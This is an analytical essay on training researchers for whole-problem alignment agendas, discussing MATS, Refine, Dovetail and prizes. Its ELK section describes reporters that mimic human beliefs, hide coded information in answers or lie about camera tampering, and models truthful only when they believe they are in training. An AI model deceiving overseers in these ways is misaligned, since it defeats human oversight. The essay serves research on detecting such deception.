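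Stars don't seem to have kept these outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous scientist in their own subfield. Consistent with this, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the star died if the star was in the more highly cited half, and by about 4% for the other half. This is only a correlation, because the two groups of subfields may differ in other ways.

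At first sight this is encouraging for alignment, since it suggests that newcomers will arrive once an originator steps back. The main trouble with the comparison is who was there to begin with. In the life-science subfields, former co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers before the death. Their decline and the outsiders' growth therefore combine to give

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5%,

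which matches the overall change that Azoulay and colleagues estimated, although they couldn't clearly distinguish it from zero. In a whole-problem programme with three to five people, nearly everyone is a collaborator. If collaborators produced 90% of the work and both groups reacted as they did in the life sciences, the total would change by

0.9 × (−20.7%) + 0.1 × 8.6% ≈ −18%.

The percentages surely wouldn't carry over exactly. But the same behaviour that slightly enlarges a large field would clearly shrink a tiny one, because so few outsiders could take an interest in it. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very different patterns of collaboration, and note that the very small teams of pure mathematics are rare in the life sciences.

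Christiano is also alive and well known. Anyone trying to revive amplification could ask him questions, which helps with tacit knowledge, but he would still overshadow them. The newcomers in the life sciences didn't continue the star's programme. They worked on the subfield's main questions with ideas from elsewhere, and since their total output didn't rise, they were giving up other work to do it. A similar change in alignment could be good for the field and still leave nobody working on amplification.

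## Learning conceptual work, and the documents written to help

Anyone who wants to continue a research programme, with or without its originator, has to learn it first. For Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, this means a lot of mathematics. So many people asked her what to study that she published a *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023), which she still uses with her students. It has 16 books, one of them unfinished, and some research papers, in roughly this order:

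| Stage | Subjects | Examples of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| General mathematics | Computational complexity, lambda calculus, tree automata, functional analysis, probability, information theory, game theory, category theory | Four chapters of Goldreich's textbook on complexity |
| AI theory | Markov decision processes, statistical learning theory, bandit problems, universal AI | Four parts of Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* |
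| Reinforcement learning theory | Regret bounds for agents that learn by acting | Six papers from 2005 to 2023 |
| Agent foundations | Decision theory | A 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares |

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. Kosoy recommends only certain chapters of most of the books, and admits she hasn't read all of them cover to cover. Even so, someone who spent two weeks on each book would need more than seven months. A mathematics graduate could skip much of the first stage and a learning theorist much of the second and third, but very few people could skip all of it.

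Newcomers also have to learn infra-Bayesianism and the rest of Kosoy's theory. She recorded *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* for her students in 2024, though they leave out some topics. Another series, *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, comes with homework for people who need to catch up on the background. The easiest introduction is probably Will Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, which explains what the programme is for but won't prepare anyone to work on it.

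### A problem for a beginner to try

One open problem in the agenda is how an agent should learn in a world with *traps*, which are mistakes it can't undo. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to a steady reward and the other to a pit it can never leave, and it can't tell which is which. Whatever it does will turn out badly in one of the two possible worlds, so no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret in both. Many regret bounds avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent can always recover.

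An obvious response is to give each possible world a prior probability and look for the policy with the best expected result, but finding that policy is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that always works. ALTER, an Israeli non-profit that has supported Kosoy's research, suggested two approaches when it listed the problem as a topic for a 2023 prize. One is to consider only finite-state policies, which have limited memory, since the best of those might be easier to find. The other is to start from a baseline policy already known to be safe and improve on it.

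A beginner can understand this problem in ten minutes, but needs the reading to know which results already exist and whether a new assumption solves the problem or merely removes it. One person who read ALTER's announcement was excited by it but felt "far from good enough" to contribute.

Someone starting in interpretability can get a result in the first week, because there are small open models, free code for reading their activations, and exercises with known answers. A typical exercise is to find an *induction head*. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (eregis, 2025) describes this as a circuit of two attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. If B followed A earlier in the text, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict B the next time A appears.

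A student can look for one by giving the model a random sequence of words twice in a row. Ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help predict the second copy, so if the predictions suddenly improve there, the model is probably using the first copy. The student then looks for heads that attend to the word after the current word's earlier occurrence, switches them off, and checks whether the improvement disappears. By the end of a month, the student might have repeated this on another model and found something small that wasn't in the exercises. The finding probably won't matter for aligning a very capable AI, but the student will have made hundreds of guesses and found out within minutes whether each was right.

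A student working on traps can also check a proof, but they can't run an experiment to find out whether their definition of a safe baseline is useful. They may only find out when someone tries to build the next part of the theory on it.

### Slow feedback and repeated ideas

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy, worried in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that alignment theory has no natural way to find out whether an insight matters. He thought this made it very easy to spend years on "fake progress", writing down ideas that only seem important. He liked ARC's way of reducing this problem, which is to reject an idea if its researchers can describe any possible situation in which the idea would fail. This takes much less time than building the system, so they can go through many ideas and expect some progress every day.

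Researchers who reject ideas because of counterexamples may reject some that would work in practice. A commenter on John Wentworth's *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) worried that people drop ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when they should drop only those guaranteed to fail. Wentworth replied that a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice, because a new field always has surprises. He considers it important how broad a class of failures a counterexample represents.

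Wentworth argues in his essay that funders shouldn't simply pay everyone who wants to try alignment research, because many newcomers start with similar ideas and so aren't the independent bets that the usual argument for funding them assumes. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning start with some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI". If those versions all fail for the same reason, funding 100 of these newcomers is closer to making 26 independent bets. People with more interest in theory tend to reinvent methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, as Wentworth did himself.

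He thought newcomers took about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful, and that they got there faster by attacking their own plans or arguing with people who had different views than by working on the details of one approach. In 2022 he trained about a dozen people with exercises like these, and estimated that the programme saved the typical participant about three years. These are his own guesses, and he called them highly subjective.

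Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disagreed that using AI to align AI was a bad idea. He thought the problem with such suggestions was that they are whole research topics, within which a newcomer still has to find a project. The field has largely sided with Hubinger, at least in what it works on. Arb Research listed 12 outputs in 2025 under the heading of using existing models to improve and align further ones. This doesn't show whether the approach will work on much more capable AI.

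Another commenter, Radford Neal, pointed out that the standard objection to an old idea may be wrong. A newcomer who keeps hearing it from a mentor may never find the flaw. Wentworth said he deliberately gave his students little direct feedback, and thought it best for people to do these exercises with peers. This seems sensible, though a group of beginners could also agree on a bad objection.

### Explanations of iterated amplification

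If beginners spend years repeating old mistakes, a good document could save a lot of time. Cotra's 2018 post on iterated amplification was an early attempt, a short account for readers who would otherwise have had to piece the idea together from Christiano's essays. From late 2018, the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, published those essays as a sequence, together with Cotra's post and Stuhlmüller's account of factored cognition. The sequence started with the basic problem and finished with the subproblems Christiano thought were still open.

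These write-ups made the idea widely known, but in 2020 Nguyen still thought another long explanation was needed. Even a better explanation probably wouldn't have led anyone to take over the programme, since Christiano himself had moved on. His next major document described a problem and invited readers to solve it.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu published ARC's report on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) in December 2021. Its main example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates a complicated set of doors, traps and other devices to keep robbers out, and people watch through a camera. They can't follow everything the AI does, so they train a model, the *predictor*, to forecast what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. They then choose actions whose predicted footage shows the diamond still there.

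The footage can still look fine after the diamond is gone. A robber, or the AI itself, might put a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain information about the tampering. ELK is the problem of getting that information out of the predictor.

A natural approach is to train a second model, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can provide correct answers only in cases they fully understand, and two different reporters would score perfectly on those cases. The *direct translator* answers using the predictor's information about the vault, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Suppose someone steals the diamond and hides the theft perfectly.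 The direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes", but people can't train on this case because they don't know the right answer.

More labelled examples wouldn't help much, since people can label only what they understand. ARC thought a solution would probably have to use the model's structure as well as its behaviour. The report presents several attempts as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where the method would produce the human simulator. It also argues that a robust solution would make many other alignment problems easier. Karnofsky's example was asking an AI whether he had missed anything that would change his mind.

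### The 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to everyone in January 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any method that survived all the published counterexamples, even if a new one could break it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a method that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break. Entrants could also win by finding new counterexamples or clarifying the problem.

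ARC listed nine features of the hardest cases, such as tampering that no later action would reveal. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish a counterexample that later entries also had to beat. People could enter as often as they liked, but couldn't expect a separate prize for each entry. They could email a rough outline for a quick opinion, and ARC promised to try to answer every question, however "dumb". It also paid four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had already made.

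By mid-January, 25 people had sent in 30 proposals, and eight of them shared $70,000, as Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported. By the deadline of 15 February there were 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000. These were the main kinds of winning idea:

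| Idea | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI | Honest answers contain information that the footage lacks | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Penalise abrupt changes of answer | The simulator's answer flips as soon as tampering becomes invisible | Tiny changes in the predictor's state may mean large changes in the world |
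| Penalise reading too much of the predictor's state | The two reporters need different parts of it | Predicting a person's belief may take less information than finding the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state first | Compression may remove what the simulator needs | The best compression may contain the person's mistakes |
| Use the reporter to edit the predictor's state | Honest edits should have plausible consequences | The reporter may learn to recognise edits and make up the consequences |
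| Train reporters for a series of ever more capable predictors | Each small step may make it easy to stay honest | A predictor may start to work in a completely new way |

The first idea was by far the most common, appearing in 16 of the 29 winning entries that ARC listed by type. In the usual version, another AI sees only the reporter's answers and has to guess the predictor's internal state. Truthful answers about the diamond should help it more than guesses based on the footage. But the reporter could vary its wording to pass on extra information, whether or not the answers were true. Entrants tried to prevent this by requiring short, consistent answers. ARC replied that the reporter could still encode information in its answers about facts that the footage doesn't settle. One such fact is whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter might lie about what people most want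 to know.

Sam Marks proposed the second idea, which ARC illustrated with a robber who puts up the screen faster on each attempt. On the ninth attempt the camera just catches the screen going up, and on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. Very little has changed in the room, so the direct translator gives almost the same answer both times, but the human simulator changes from "no" to "yes". A penalty for sudden changes in the answer should therefore favour the translator. However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes the meaning.

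ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and it admitted that it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. These 197 proposals are better evidence that newcomers repeat each other than Wentworth's personal impression is. Still, the entrants had all read the same report, with the same examples, so some similarity was inevitable. Many of the repeated ideas also won prizes, so they weren't necessarily bad.

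Karnofsky expected most entrants to spend over half their time trying to understand the rules. Coming up with a proposal could be much quicker, and one experienced AI researcher did it in about an hour. He felt that his background had helped a lot with understanding the report and finding the flaw in his own idea, but not much with the proposal itself.

### What the entrants did next

Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, and one of the winners, Jacob Hilton, later became ARC's executive director. He had a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on training from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability, according to MATS's profile, *Jacob Hilton*. Christiano took over as executive director when he came back to ARC in 2026, and wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that Hilton was staying as vice-president of research. Hilton's path is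 consistent with the contest having led him to ARC, but these accounts don't establish that it did.

Many other winners were already in the field. Beth Barnes had worked on debate at OpenAI, and Abram Demski was a long-standing researcher in agent foundations. Arb Research's 2025 survey lists six winners among the safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Marks and Karnofsky. This is weak evidence that the contest recruited people to ELK, because some of the six were in the field before the contest and both companies work on many other safety problems.

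ARC had changed direction by 2025, but its work on heuristic explanations is partly another attempt to solve the same problem. Christiano hopes that such an explanation could reveal, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) still lacks an agreed test. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic choosing alignment problems for AI agents to work on picked failures with public benchmarks, and gave ELK as an example of a task that is hard to supervise.

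### A list of problems for other fields

The Alignment Team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an agenda in 2025 that requires newcomers to learn less. The team sketches an argument that a system would be safe, such as the safety case based on debate, and looks for steps that nobody can yet justify. It then turns those gaps into questions for specialists, so that a complexity theorist, for example, can work on one without first learning everything about alignment.

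The institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, also arranges its problems by academic field. AISI's *Learning Theory* page treats many alignment failures as failures of learning. A model may do well in training and then act unsafely because its inputs are unfamiliar or its reward was badly specified. Learning theorists already study how training affects behaviour on new inputs, so they can start with methods they know.

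This seems to have attracted much more interest than ELK did. The project's first funding round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions, but the project also offered grants, so it is hard to tell how much of the interest came from the problem list. One drawback of the approach is that somebody has to make sure the answers fit together, and a specialist who answers one question well may never learn enough about the whole argument to help with that.

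### Prizes for other problems

Before ELK, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Christiano ran another alignment contest, the AI Alignment Prize, which they started in November 2017. They were so pleased with the first-round entries that they tripled the prize money, according to *AI alignment prize winners and next round* (2018), and six people shared $15,000. Entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, according to LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. The organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time it took to run the contest.

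The AI Alignment Awards later offered up to $100,000 for work on two questions: why AI systems learn the wrong goals and how to keep them open to correction. Entrants needed no experience in AI safety. ALTER offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda by October 2023, with a possible research job for the winner. This prize required far more background than the others. It doesn't seem to have drawn many people in, since the agenda stayed tiny afterwards.

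ARC's second contest, in 2026, had a numerical score. According to AIcrowd, which ran it with ARC, each contestant's program gets the weights of networks whose weights are random, and has to estimate each neuron's average output over random inputs within a fixed limit on computation. The program could run the network on many inputs, but halving the typical error would take four times as many. ARC hopes that methods based on the weights can do better.

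The task gives a beginner an obvious place to start. If a neuron in the first layer has weights *w* and the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the weighted sum is also normal, with standard deviation |*w*|. The neuron replaces negative values with zero, so its average output is exactly

|*w*| / √(2π) ≈ 0.40 |*w*|.

The second layer is harder because its inputs are no longer normal or independent of each other. A contestant can try an approximation, compare it with a long simulation and watch the errors build up from layer to layer. The score for each network is

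(mean squared error in the final layer) × max(0.5, computation used / budget),

and lower is better. Anyone can find out within minutes whether a new idea improved it.

The contest began with a prize pool of $100,000, and one contestant, jamesrahenry, later put the total at over $150,000 in *Predicting a network without running*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set aside $30,000 over two phases for the methods that most improve its understanding, which it would choose at its own discretion. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* explain that ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by AI, even though these could improve the score. The contest gives beginners quick feedback, but ARC still has to judge for itself which results matter to its programme.

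### Understanding a problem without knowing where to start

The case for writing good problem statements rests largely on the ELK contest. Within about six weeks, a dense technical report and some prize money drew 197 proposals on a problem hardly anyone had worked on before. Some people who understood the report still didn't take part. One machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience thought of two strategies after two hours of reading. They seemed so easy to come up with that the engineer suspected a misunderstanding and didn't want to waste ARC's time by submitting them.

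eregis, a physicist, had a different difficulty. The idea of ELK made philosophical sense, but eregis couldn't turn it into experiments on current models, and found interpretability more approachable. During a two-week visit to ARC in late 2025, the staff suggested small projects that suited a background in statistical physics. eregis was surprised by how concrete the problems were, and how much of a normal day went into arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

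By then ARC had moved on to problems that are easier to state mathematically, and its researchers could also choose suitable ones for eregis in person. Either difference might explain why eregis could now get started. The first explanation would be encouraging for people who write agendas, but the second would suggest that documents can't replace personal guidance.

One alignment researcher has compared the situation with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Many complexity theorists would love to answer it, but they don't just tell students to work on the hard part, and it is even slightly embarrassing to announce that you are trying to solve it. Theorists have proved that several classes of technique can't settle the question, so they tend to work on related ones, such as how large a circuit must be to compute a particular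 function. They have technical reasons to expect that they will have to answer these related questions along the way, though an outsider may see them as distractions.

The same could be true of alignment, and if so, it is unfair to accuse everyone who works on a side problem of avoiding the real one. But alignment researchers have much less to guide their choice, because they have no comparable proofs about which approaches must fail. The person who prompted the comparison agreed that there still weren't good resources that even state the hard part clearly. A complexity theorist can explain to a student why circuits matter, while someone new to alignment might spend years on a side problem without finding out whether it is relevant to aligning a very capable AI.

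## Too few mentors, and the fellowships meant to supply them

An experienced researcher can save a beginner months by suggesting a suitable problem or explaining why an idea failed when someone tried it before. ARC's staff did this for eregis in two weeks. But three to five researchers working in a whole-problem paradigm can't mentor many people, and most of those they train will probably end up working on something else. If each mentor produces, on average, less than one future mentor, the paradigm can't grow from its own trainees.

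### The replacement rate

A population replaces itself if each adult has, on average, one child who reaches adulthood. The same calculation works for mentors:

replacement rate = trainees per mentor per year × years of mentoring × share who stay on the programme × share of those who become mentors.

Suppose a mentor takes two trainees a year for five years. If 20% of them stay on the programme and 30% of those go on to mentor others, the rate is

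2 × 5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Ten mentors would leave six successors, and those six would leave three or four. These numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have measured the real ones for any whole-problem paradigm, but they help show what each remedy is meant to change.

| Factor | In the example | Needed for a rate of 1 | Remedies that could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees per mentor per year | 2 | 3.3 | Group meetings, peer tutoring |
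| Years of mentoring | 5 | 8.3 | Steady funding for senior researchers |
| Share who stay on the programme | 20% | 33% | Better selection, longer fellowships, paid jobs |
| Share of those who become mentors | 30% | 50% | Support for people starting their own groups |

Raising any one factor by two-thirds would be enough, and so would raising all four by about 14%. But the factors affect each other. A mentor who takes twice as many trainees has half as much time for each, so a smaller share of them may learn enough to stay.

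A programme can survive with a rate below one, because some people teach themselves. Originators have to, since nobody else is working on their idea when they start. If two people per five-year generation become mentors this way, and the rate among trainees is 0.6, the number of mentors settles at 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5. At a rate of 0.8, it settles at ten. The learning-theoretic agenda had three FTEs in both of Arb Research's surveys, which fits a stable number better than a steady decline.

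Luck also matters a lot with numbers this small. In the example, each of a mentor's ten trainees has a 6% chance of becoming a mentor, so the chance that none of them does is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%.

Narrow agendas can produce enough mentors simply by training many people. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has mentored about 60 people at MATS, the largest research fellowship in AI safety. Even if only 6% of them became mentors, he would have three or four successors. The real share is probably higher, since interpretability has many more jobs.

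### Mentors and places at MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs early-career researchers with mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. It has grown very quickly from its first full-scale cohort (MATS, *Summer 2022*) to its summer 2026 cohort (MATS, *Summer 2026*). The table also includes the winter cohorts (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues; MATS, 2026).

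| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | Over 50 | Under 1.8 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors rose about fourteenfold in four years, while the number of fellows roughly quadrupled. Several mentors often share a fellow, so a ratio of 1.2 doesn't mean mentors have time to spare. But the field can find 100 mentors for one summer, so it doesn't have a general shortage of people willing to give a beginner an hour a week.

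Whole-problem work gets a small part of this. MATS lists eight streams, each a research agenda led by one or more mentors, in its theory track for autumn 2026. Two of them, ARC's stream and Abram Demski's on agent foundations, clearly belong to programmes described earlier. Demski's is about when one learning system should come to trust another. A third aims at a theory of intelligence for many interacting agents. The others cover topics including the moral status of AI systems, proofs that an AI's output is correct, and theories of how networks learn and represent things. By comparison, 34 streams took applicants from the empirical track in summer 2026, excluding Nanda's stream and three that withdrew, according to MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*.

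MATS asks outside advisers to rate prospective mentors and then turns some away, so the eight streams don't show how many theorists would be willing to mentor. The applications are better evidence of whether theory places are scarce. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, each of whom could choose several tracks. Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and those at the top got offers while the rest went on a waiting list.

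| | Ticked theory | Ticked empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 | 147 |
| Offered a place | 36 | 107 |
| Waiting list | 39 | 40 |

Of the 126 offers, 36 went to people who had ticked the theory track, but this probably overstates how well theory did. Only 19 offers went to people who hadn't ticked the empirical track, so at least 17 of the 36 had ticked both, and some of those presumably joined empirical streams.

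The waiting list is better evidence that mentors are the bottleneck. Of the applicants whom at least one stream wanted, 52% of those who had ticked theory got no offer, compared with 27% of those who had ticked empirical. People who ticked theory made up 31% of applicants but 62% of the waiting list. This suggests that theory mentors ran out of places before they ran out of people they would have accepted. It isn't conclusive, since theory mentors may simply have ranked more people per place, and the two groups overlap.

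Supervision looks similar in both tracks. Demski offers each fellow an hour a week plus a two-hour group meeting. At ARC, a fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, often two or three, and spends about a quarter of the time working with other researchers or learning about their work. Many empirical mentors also offer an hour a week. The tracks differ mainly in what a fellow can finish in ten weeks. Fellows in the summer's largest empirical stream started by hearing dozens of project pitches from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, and their projects usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. MATS expects its theory fellows to also produce something concrete by the end, but says many will still be refining their results after they leave.

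### What employers want

In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people in AI safety, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) reports the results and sorts researchers into three types. Connectors come up with research directions by linking theory to experiments, iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and amplifiers manage people and projects.

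Nearly every organisation wanted Iterators or Amplifiers, and few wanted Connectors without a strong record. Some interviewees said they could use 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. When asked whether another "big ideas" person would help, one replied that the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people had bad ones. Funders of independent researchers likewise preferred proposals within a few established directions to many speculative new ones. Universities were somewhat keener on Connectors than companies and small non-profits were.

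Connectors don't necessarily originate whole-problem paradigms. The examples include Christiano, but also Buck Shlegeris, who runs a control organisation, and the report says that most Connectors can design and run experiments. But yams and colleagues believed there were few opportunities for purer theorists whose research doesn't build on current machine learning.

A reader reasonably objected that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small safety organisations exist to pursue one founder's idea, so they already have a Connector and want people to help. We would also expect them to want helpers if Soares is right that putting several research leaders on one project doesn't speed it up. The value of a new research direction would show up in the organisations that Connectors start, and yams replied that the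 report had deliberately said little about those.

Still, according to the interviews, there were hardly any jobs a new theorist could apply for in 2024. That lowers the share of trainees who stay, however good their mentors are. It also affected training, as MATS concluded that it should favour Iterators in its intake because they are easier to identify, train and place. MATS also wanted to keep room for Connectors, and thought that judging them on short-term output would harm their development.

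The interviews also suggest that the field had enough aspiring Connectors but lacked a way to turn them into experienced ones. Apparently more were applying to MATS and similar programmes than the field could use. According to yams and colleagues, people get better at reasoning about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it, ideally while arguing regularly with a range of experts, who are busy and often hard to reach. This takes a long time and yields little along the way, so it is expensive to do for many people.

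Demand may be changing. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI runs more of the experiments. At the time, though, these employers still strongly preferred Iterators. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the interviewer replied that MATS hadn't formally checked but thought they were directionally correct.

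They also described a different shortage of mentors from the one at MATS. Organisations with money to hire often couldn't take on junior researchers because they had too few senior people to supervise them. So they hired people who needed little supervision, usually on the recommendation of someone they trusted. Resolution, a newer organisation that MATS alumni helped found, has decided not to train junior researchers at all. Mentoring someone for an hour a week over one summer is much easier than supervising them daily for several years, but a whole-problem paradigm probably needs the daily supervision more.

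### Where fellows go afterwards

Most MATS fellows stay in AI safety. MATS says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports an earlier survey in which 78% of 72 respondents were working on alignment or control, at an organisation or independently. The respondents made up 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, and people who had left the field were probably less likely to answer.

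These shares are far above the 20% in the replacement-rate example, but they include fellows who leave theory for other work. A fellow who spends ten weeks with Demski and then takes an interpretability job at Anthropic counts as a success for MATS, even though agent foundations loses a researcher. Applying the model would require the share of theory fellows who still do theory a few years later, and the published totals don't separate theory from the rest.

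MATS's effect on the share who become mentors is equally uncertain. When MATS surveyed mentors in winter 2023–24, they thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they had supervised could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 16% could found a new research organisation. Founding an organisation is probably closer to what an originator has to do. But the 16% figure is based on mentors' guesses about ability, and 52% of that cohort's presentations were on interpretability.

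The benefits alumni report also bear on who stays. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV is most useful in areas with many vacancies, and less useful to someone who wants to join CORAL, which had two FTEs in the 2025 count.

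### Trying to produce originators

The most direct attempt to create new whole-problem researchers was Refine, an incubator that the AI safety company Conjecture ran in 2022. Adam Shimi, who led it, wanted people who would pursue their own radically different agendas, as Christiano, Kosoy and Wentworth had. In terms of the model, he was trying to get more people to become originators without an existing programme to join. Participants got feedback from Shimi but, unlike MATS fellows, weren't apprenticed to a mentor with an agenda.

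In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi counted none of Refine's five participants as a success. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment.

Refine did better on other measures. Its participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

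Five people are too few to show that the idea can't work. If each had a 20% chance of producing a radically new agenda, there would still be a 33% chance that none of them did. A 20% success rate would be very high for a field with only a handful of such agendas. The result is good evidence only against success rates of about 45% or more.

Shimi blamed the selection and the teaching. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities with a long interest in AI risk, so his applicants were alike in many ways and he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He thought participants needed to be able to generate ideas, learn from mistakes, tolerate the insecurity of independent research and want to start on conceptual alignment at once. Most of the five did well on these overall, but each needed to improve on at least one. He would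 also have started the teaching with a survey of the field and exercises in finding holes in models of alignment.

Selection is hard to improve. When MATS (2026) compared applications with mentors' later ratings of the fellows, the information in the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. Scores on a coding test helped to predict who got in but not who did well. The analysis included only applicants who got in, which makes any predictor look weaker. But potential originators are probably even harder to identify from their applications, and most of the people interviewed in 2024 thought it took extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks.

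Shimi didn't run a second cohort of Refine. By then, MATS and PIBBSS, a fellowship now called Principles of Intelligence, were doing much of what he had wanted it to do. PIBBSS had also gone further in bringing in people from other fields, though it struggled with the fields most distant from alignment, such as the social sciences. Shimi had also come to doubt the goal, because creating researchers who might find the right approach leaves the hardest question to them, and he preferred to work on it himself. In any small programme, mentoring takes time away from research. If Kosoy spends a year teaching, the person who knows the most about her theory makes less progress on it.

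### How long it takes to get started

The Dovetail fellowship has the more modest aim of bringing people into agent foundations to work on an existing agenda. Alex Altair, who was a MATS scholar before becoming a mentor himself, set it up in late 2024 after leading a similar project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. He interviewed four of the 14 applicants and accepted three. A fourth fellow, who had worked with him at AI Safety Camp, also took part.

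The first phase lasted three months. In his retrospective on Dovetail, Altair lists eight posts by the fellows. Four explained existing research, two contained small original results and two set out ideas that weren't yet formal. There were no papers, because he didn't think any of the results merited one. He found that bringing the fellows up to speed took about three months, as it had with people at AI Safety Camp.

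This is a serious problem for short fellowships. If the first three months go on background, a fellow in a ten-week programme leaves before starting the research. They will have spent the programme learning that they don't know enough, while another fellow finishes an experiment. MATS reduces the problem by choosing people who already know a lot of mathematics and by offering extensions of 6 to 12 months. In recent cohorts, about 80% of those who applied for an extension got one. Altair extended Dovetail by about four months for the same reason.

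Altair mentioned other projects of similar length, at AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS, that did produce papers. He thought the difference was mostly that they had an empirical core. In three months, a group can train a small model, run an experiment and write up the result, even if it is unexpected. He also thought the difference was partly due to his own skill, and knew of researchers who had taken no longer to produce the kind of results he wanted.

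In the retrospective, Altair is frank about the limit on how many trainees one mentor can supervise. He let all four fellows choose the project that interested them most, and found that he couldn't keep up with the technical details of four projects. He also wrote that he hadn't produced a result himself in three years of research, and was unsure how good he was at research or at leading it. A mentor with that record would have a lot of competition in interpretability, but agent foundations has so few mentors that beginners may have to train under people who are still learning themselves.

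Money also limited the programme. It had a $60,000 grant and by mid-February had spent about $24,000 on pay, at $25 an hour. That paid for roughly 1,000 hours of research, or about six weeks of full-time work per fellow. Each MATS fellow now gets a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 of computing. Altair was impressed by his applicants and wished he could fund more of them.

Dovetail has continued, with Alfred Harwood helping to run it. Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow in a later cohort, started in November 2025 and worked on a theorem that agents able to handle a wide range of goals must contain a model of the world. He extended it to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them. The first cohort didn't reach this sort of result, and he seems to have had much longer than three months. In the 2025 headcount, Dovetail had five of the eight FTEs at agent foundations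 organisations. That is growth for such a small area, though it depends on grants that have to be renewed.

### Teaching without enough mentors

AFFINE, a month-long seminar in 2026 on aligning superintelligent AI, had its 30 participants teach each other. Most had a scientific or technical background. The organisers chose peer teaching because they believed there weren't enough good mentors for everyone, and that working under a mentor discourages the independence they wanted.

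They built an app where participants could list topics they were willing to explain and others could book a session. A participant who wanted to understand a piece of decision theory would find someone who knew it, and could then teach it to the next person. Mentors, including Demski and Kosoy, gave talks and individual advice, some for only part of the month. But participants learned mostly from each other, often at a whiteboard.

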